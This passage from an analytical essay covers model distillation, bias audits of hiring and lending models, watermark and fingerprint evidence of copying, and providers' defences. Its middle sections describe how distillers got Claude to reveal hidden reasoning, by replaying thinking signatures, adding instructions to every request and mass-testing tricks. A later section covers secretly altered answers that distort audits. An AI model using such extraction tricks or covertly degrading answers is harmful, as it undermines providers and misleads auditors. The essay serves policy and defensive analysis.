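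An auditor hired by the company avoids these risks, and some laws make companies hire one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that score or select candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

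The auditor works from records of the tool's past decisions, or from test data if there are too few records, so there is no need to extract a copy. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, they calculate

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

If a tool selects 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.67. Federal guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

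The rules also let several employers share an audit if each contributes its data. Suppose ten employers use the same tool and have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. At one employer the tool selects 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and at the other nine it selects half of each. The combined rates are 51 and 49 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.96. The published summary would show near parity even though the first employer selected women at two-thirds the rate of men.

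For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

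The city also made little effort to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them did not reach the right department.

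### Telling auditors from competitors

Model owners can reasonably object to any general exemption for auditors, because a rule that protects anyone who claims to be auditing would also protect a competitor who lies about it. A company prepared to open thousands of accounts under false names could easily pose as an auditor. Even an honest auditor's copy is a risk to the owner, since a rival who obtained a copy of a simple lending formula would have the product itself.

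Even honest researchers can lose control of what they are given. Meta originally released LLaMA's weights only to researchers and other applicants it had approved, but the weights leaked online within about a week. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got data on tens of millions of Facebook users from a Cambridge University researcher who had collected it through an app presented as a tool for psychologists.

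For large language models, limits on an exemption could meet much of this objection. If the exemption covered 10,000 queries per audit, an auditor could use 5,000 for each of two groups and measure the gap in approval rates to within about two percentage points. At the length Lambert assumed for the exchanges with Claude, 10,000 exchanges would yield at most 250 million tokens, about 6 per cent of what Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil DeepSeek-R1. But a few thousand answers can be enough to copy one narrow skill, so the exemption would also have to limit the subject of the queries. Answers about matched job candidates are of little use to someone who wants to build a programming assistant. A cap on queries would not protect the lending formula, because three queries are enough to copy it.

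Auditors could also register by depositing a dated plan with a regulator or a university, which would reveal it to the model's owner only after the audit. Godinot and colleagues warn that regulatory audits are usually announced or easy to detect, which gives the owner a chance to cheat. They also cite a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. The dated plan would distinguish an auditor from a competitor who claims to be auditing only after getting caught. It would not stop the owner from closing the auditor's accounts during the audit, unless the auditor gave up secrecy and asked the regulator to intervene.

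Confidentiality rules would deal with leaks. The auditor could publish the findings and the queries, keep the copy private, and delete it after a fixed period. Once it is deleted, however, an owner who disputes the findings can say that the copy was inaccurate, and nobody can check. Leaving the copy with a regulator would solve this, provided the regulator can keep it secure.

Under supervised access, the auditor tests the model on the owner's machines or in a secure facility and leaves with only the results, so there is no outside copy. This suits an owner who fears leaks, but it makes the auditor dependent on the owner's cooperation. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies repeatedly delayed promised data or supplied data with errors that undermined published research.

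Supervised auditors also need to query the model through ordinary accounts that the owner can't recognise as an auditor's, to check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. Supervised access therefore works best where the law also allows unannounced testing under invented names.

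## What does a stolen model cost its owner and other users?

Owners resist extraction mainly because they expect a copy to cost them money. A cheap copy can take their customers, shorten their lead and push down their prices. But their defences also harm other people, including paying customers whose requests they block by mistake and auditors whose queries look like a copier's.

### Lost sales, lost time and lower prices

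Suppose a company sells $100 million worth of answers a month and spends half of that on running the model. A rival distils the model, which lets it launch a cheaper one three months sooner. A tenth of the owner's customers switch to it. Over the three months the owner loses $30 million in sales but saves $15 million on serving those customers, so its profit falls by $15 million. To keep its other customers, it cuts its prices by 10 per cent. This reduces its profit by another $9 million a month, or $27 million over the three months, because serving those customers costs as much as before.

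The owner's profit falls by $42 million, but nearly two-thirds of that loss is money saved by customers who stayed and now pay less for the same model. Customers who switched also pay less. Customers could still lose in the long run if owners who expect copying spend less on developing the next model.

This calculation is hard to do for a real model because it requires knowing how much sooner the rival launched because of the copying, and how many customers would have gone to another cheap model anyway. The public accusations mostly concern the copier's savings, not the owner's losses, and don't quantify either. Anthropic wrote in February that distillers get powerful abilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote of "significantly shorter" development times.

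Some figures in the literature measure something other than the cost of a stolen model. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues cite a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a striking real-world example of the dangers of extraction. The criminals imitated a company director's voice, but nothing in the survey's account shows that they had copied anyone's model.

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue come closer to an answer in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers buy access to many models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average but still handled about 80 per cent of the text, so open models had taken less business than their prices would suggest. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could have saved almost $25 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was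 both better and cheaper. However, the study covers all open models, not just those distilled from other developers' models.

The accounts of MiniMax, one of the accused companies, give a rough upper limit on the sales Anthropic could have lost to it. To list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax had to publish its revenue, which was about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, or $6 million a month. Anthropic was selling more than $400 million a month by August 2025. If all of MiniMax's revenue had come from former Claude customers now paying a sixth of the old price, Anthropic would have lost about $35 million a month, or less than 9 per cent of its sales. The true loss must have been far smaller, since most of MiniMax's revenue came from consumer products such as companion chatbots and video. But the accounts exclude anyone who downloaded MiniMax's open-weight models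 and paid it nothing, and they end before most of the campaigns that Anthropic has described.

Prices fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1, which cost $2.19 per million tokens of output when OpenAI was charging $60 for its comparable model, o1. OpenAI launched o1's successor, o3, at $40 in April 2025 and cut the price to $8 in June, which it attributed to running the model more efficiently. Competition from DeepSeek may have contributed, but it is impossible to tell how much, or how much of R1's low price came from distillation. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a single day after R1's release, but it sells chips rather than models, and its shares recovered within months.

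Copiers also pay for at least some of their queries. Claude Opus has a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens estimated for Alibaba from May to July would have been worth between $8 million and $94 million, depending on the mix of input and output.

Anthropic probably received much less than that. The agencies say the Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A flat monthly fee is profitable when most subscribers use only part of their allowance, but distillers use all of it. If a proxy service pays with a stolen card, the cardholder's bank takes the money back, and Anthropic isn't paid for the computing it supplied.

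### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner can look for evidence of copying in the suspect model or in its own account records. One way to mark a model's answers is with a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens afresh at each step, and the model slightly favours green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text is about half green. For a text of $T$ tokens, $G$ of them green, the owner calculates

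$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}.$$

With 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high only slightly more than once in 100,000 times.

A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, could detect this in an open-weight student, with a similarly small chance of error, even when only 5 per cent of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. But Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the mark completely, either by having another model paraphrase the answers before training or by correcting the student's word choices afterwards.

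The small chance of error also accounts only for coincidence. A developer who trains on web pages containing a chatbot's marked answers will have the mark in its model without ever querying the chatbot. Marks can also be forged. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) worked out the pattern of several watermarks from a model's answers for under $50, and could then write text that passed as marked more than 80 per cent of the time. Somebody who wanted to frame a company could put such text where the company collects its training data.

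An owner can fingerprint its model without changing any of the model's answers. It looks for inputs on which the model behaves oddly and checks whether a suspected copy does the same. Suppose a lender's model has 20 such quirks. For example, it might refuse applicants with exactly two children but approve them if they had one or three. If an unrelated model had an even chance of matching each quirk, its chance of matching all 20 would be about one in a million.

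Unrelated models often share quirks because their developers used the same public data. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021) therefore chose inputs on which copies made the same mistakes as the original but independently trained models did not. In their tests on small images, every copy matched the original more closely on these inputs than any independent model did. An earlier fingerprinting method ranked a copy above an independent model only 63 per cent of the time.

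A dishonest owner can falsely accuse others of theft by choosing inputs that most models get wrong in the same way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* and produced false evidence against independent models, including Amazon's commercial image recognition service. Making accusers register their inputs in advance does not prevent this, because the same inputs also fool models trained later. A court would need a neutral expert to choose the inputs, or at least to test them on several models known not to be stolen.

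An owner can also check a suspect model for traces of its own training data, much as in membership inference, because a copy inherits some of the original's extra certainty about that data. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) could identify stolen image classifiers with more than 99 per cent confidence after revealing only 50 of the owner's training examples. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues later found that the test also wrongly flagged models as stolen when their developers had used different training data of the same kind. This could easily happen to two lenders with similar customers. Even if the error rate really were 1 per cent, an owner who tested 500 models that weren't stolen would wrongly flag about five of them.

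Account records are another kind of evidence, because they can show who sent the queries. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the timing of the queries with MiniMax's public product plans. This comparison supports the attribution to MiniMax, but it can't show which answers went into the model. Proxy services also use keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the account holder may be a victim.

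A model calling itself by a rival's name is weak evidence of copying, though some people treat it as proof, because this can happen in many other ways. Chatbots' answers are all over the web, often with the chatbot's name in them, and a developer who trains on web pages picks them up. In December 2023, Google's Gemini told people who asked in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a chatbot made by Baidu, and Chinese web text is a likelier explanation than covert copying from Baidu. Whoever runs a model can also tell it in hidden instructions what to call itself. A Moonshot or DeepSeek customer who got the answer "I am Claude" may have been talking to Claude, since both companies forwarded requests to it.

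Suppose half of all distilled models use the teacher's name, and so do a fifth of models whose developers never queried the teacher. A model's use of the name then raises the odds that it was distilled by a factor of only 2.5. The name's absence also proves little, because a careful copier deletes it from the training data.

### Guarding the reasoning

Owners would rather prevent copying than prove it afterwards, and in autumn 2026 they concentrated on protecting their models' full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. When Claude replies, Anthropic's API returns a "thinking signature", a code that refers to the full reasoning and lets Claude resume it at the next step. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer by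 adding an instruction to every request. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who used similar methods from early July. They manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, but did not break its encryption or get direct access to stored conversations.

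According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic now runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to retrieve reasoning, and restricts the transfer of reasoning records between models, conversations and accounts. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. In October the company reported that extraction had fallen by 90 to 99 per cent, which is equivalent to the "10 to 100 times lower" in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

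Anthropic's figure is its own estimate of the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, and it can only include distillers Anthropic has noticed. If some distillers responded to the defences by disguising themselves better, the defences would appear to have worked. The figure also excludes ordinary answers and anything the same companies took from other American laboratories. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet made a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the defences together, and that it does not know how long the results will last.

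The tokens left after such a cut could still be useful. If Alibaba's 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens fell by 99 per cent, 15 to 38 billion would be left, several times the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 90 per cent cut would leave ten times as many. Only some of Alibaba's tokens were reasoning, so the comparison overstates what it would have for distillation.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement, but a distiller needs only one trick that works repeatedly. At a 0.2 per cent success rate, 24 of the 12,000 tricks tried on Claude would have worked.

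It is also uncertain how much distillers need the exact reasoning. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from high-level summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that data readily available through current APIs could improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden text, once the student had also gone through reinforcement learning. Both results may hold, because Javaheri and colleagues consider information good enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning, and OpenAI's summaries may have revealed less. Heavier reinforcement learning may also have closed a gap that light training left open. Since serious copiers use reinforcement learning, a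 count of stolen reasoning tokens probably overstates how much the defences have slowed them.

### Blocked requests and broken software

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. That would hardly affect someone who asks Claude a few questions a day. But an AI agent may make 1,000 requests during a long task. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them is wrongly blocked is 63 per cent, if the errors fall at random.

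Even if a classifier wrongly blocks at most 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, a large share of the requests it blocks can be legitimate. Suppose one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them. In a million requests, it blocks 900 extraction attempts and up to 999 legitimate requests, so more than half of its blocks could be mistakes. The share may be smaller, because extraction may be more common or the actual error rate well below the limit, but how often a block is justified can't be worked out from the 0.1 per cent limit alone.

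Radar Digital reports that on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for certain requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including suspected distillation. The charges apply in categories where Anthropic estimates a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The policy makes mass probing more expensive for distillers, but it can also charge customers whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake.

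Other developers had to change their software. Since 31 August, new API accounts have been unable to edit certain earlier parts of a conversation on compatible models, because editing the context is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Programs also commonly shorten old messages to avoid paying for them again at every step. OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that follows an edited message. Hiding reasoning from distillers also hides it from the people responsible for an agent. O’Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it is going wrong.

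### Exposed conversations and stolen keys

Distillers have more directly harmed people who never knowingly dealt with them, or who thought they were using only a Chinese model. Among the Kimi requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic thinks the sender probably belonged to the Chinese military. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working login details. DeepSeek forwarded the specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. Investigators at Anthropic, an American competitor, were therefore able to read secrets that these customers had entrusted to the company whose model they thought they were using.

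Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, and says the practice probably breaks privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms. The exposure extends beyond China, because much of the forwarded or replayed traffic came through routing services that Americans and Europeans commonly use, although Anthropic has no indication that Xiaomi's replaying exposed Americans' data. Some proxy operators also save and sell their users' conversations with Claude.

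The proxies also depend on stolen keys. One criminal whom Anthropic tracked downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there. The owner of a stolen API key gets the bill for its use. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief who used one victim's cloud account to the limit could run up $46,000 a day in model fees. The victim's own software may also stop working, because the thief has used up the account's allowance or the provider has banned the account for distillation.

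### Altered answers and bias audits

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to go further than blocking suspected distillers and "subtly alter responses" to them, so that the answers are less useful as training data. A distiller may train on slightly wrong answers for weeks, whereas it would notice failed requests and could open another account.

Companies are told to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for volumes of traffic typical of a large business, but these warning signs also fit auditors. An auditor who wants to know whether a language model ranks women's CVs below men's may open an account and send 10,000 nearly identical CVs on the first day.

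Suppose the provider reverses a share $r$ of the model's yes-or-no answers at random. If the model would approve a share $p$ of a group, the auditor sees

$$p(1-r)+(1-p)r=r+(1-2r)p.$$

The difference between two groups therefore shrinks to $1-2r$ times its true size, which makes a biased model look fairer than it is. If the provider becomes suspicious halfway through, a fair model can look biased, because an auditor who sends all the men's CVs first gets true answers about men and altered ones about women. The table assumes approval rates of 60 and 40 per cent for the biased model and 60 per cent for both groups in the fair one.

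| Share of answers reversed | Biased model, true gap 20 points: gap measured | Fair model, only women's answers altered: gap measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 18 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 16 points | 2 points |
| 25% | 10 points | 5 points |

With 5,000 queries for each group, an auditor can normally measure the gap to within about two points, so the false 5-point gap in the last row would look real. Mixing the two groups' CVs at random prevents this error, but the measured gap still shrinks. The auditor could correct for this by dividing the measured gap by $1-2r$, but only the provider knows $r$, and real alterations may not be random.

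The first row is close to what an owner needs to trace a copy. *DAWN* (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an API give false answers to fewer than 0.5 per cent of queries, with a different set of queries for each customer. A copy trained on those answers tends to repeat them, which reveals the copying and identifies the account. So few false answers would barely affect most audits. Spoiling the data for training takes many more, and even then it may not work well, since some of the student models that Allouah and colleagues trained partly overcame such distortion. The agencies say that the distillers have sophisticated systems for detecting countermeasures. A university researcher is less likely to have one, so altered answers could mislead auditors more often than the companies they are meant for.

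Anti-distillation systems would also give a dishonest owner an excuse. If an auditor finds that its account received different answers from those ordinary users receive, the owner can say, perhaps truthfully, that the system mistook the audit for an attack.

Anthropic has already tried something similar for another purpose. Willison (2026) pointed out that the documentation for Claude Fable 5 described hidden measures that made the model less effective at helping people develop leading language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Users would not have known when they were affected, although the company's measures against distillation were visible. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected. Hidden changes to answers are therefore technically practical, and people who depend on accurate answers for research have good reason to fear them.

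A visible refusal does less damage to an audit than a silently altered answer. The auditor knows which answers are missing, can report how many, and can ask again from another account. Auditors can check for altered answers by repeating some of their queries through an ordinary customer's account, as with the canaries that Godinot and colleagues studied. Providers could also keep a record of every answer they changed and show it to a regulator. Before publishing, an auditor who had deposited a plan in advance could then ask the regulator which answers to discard.
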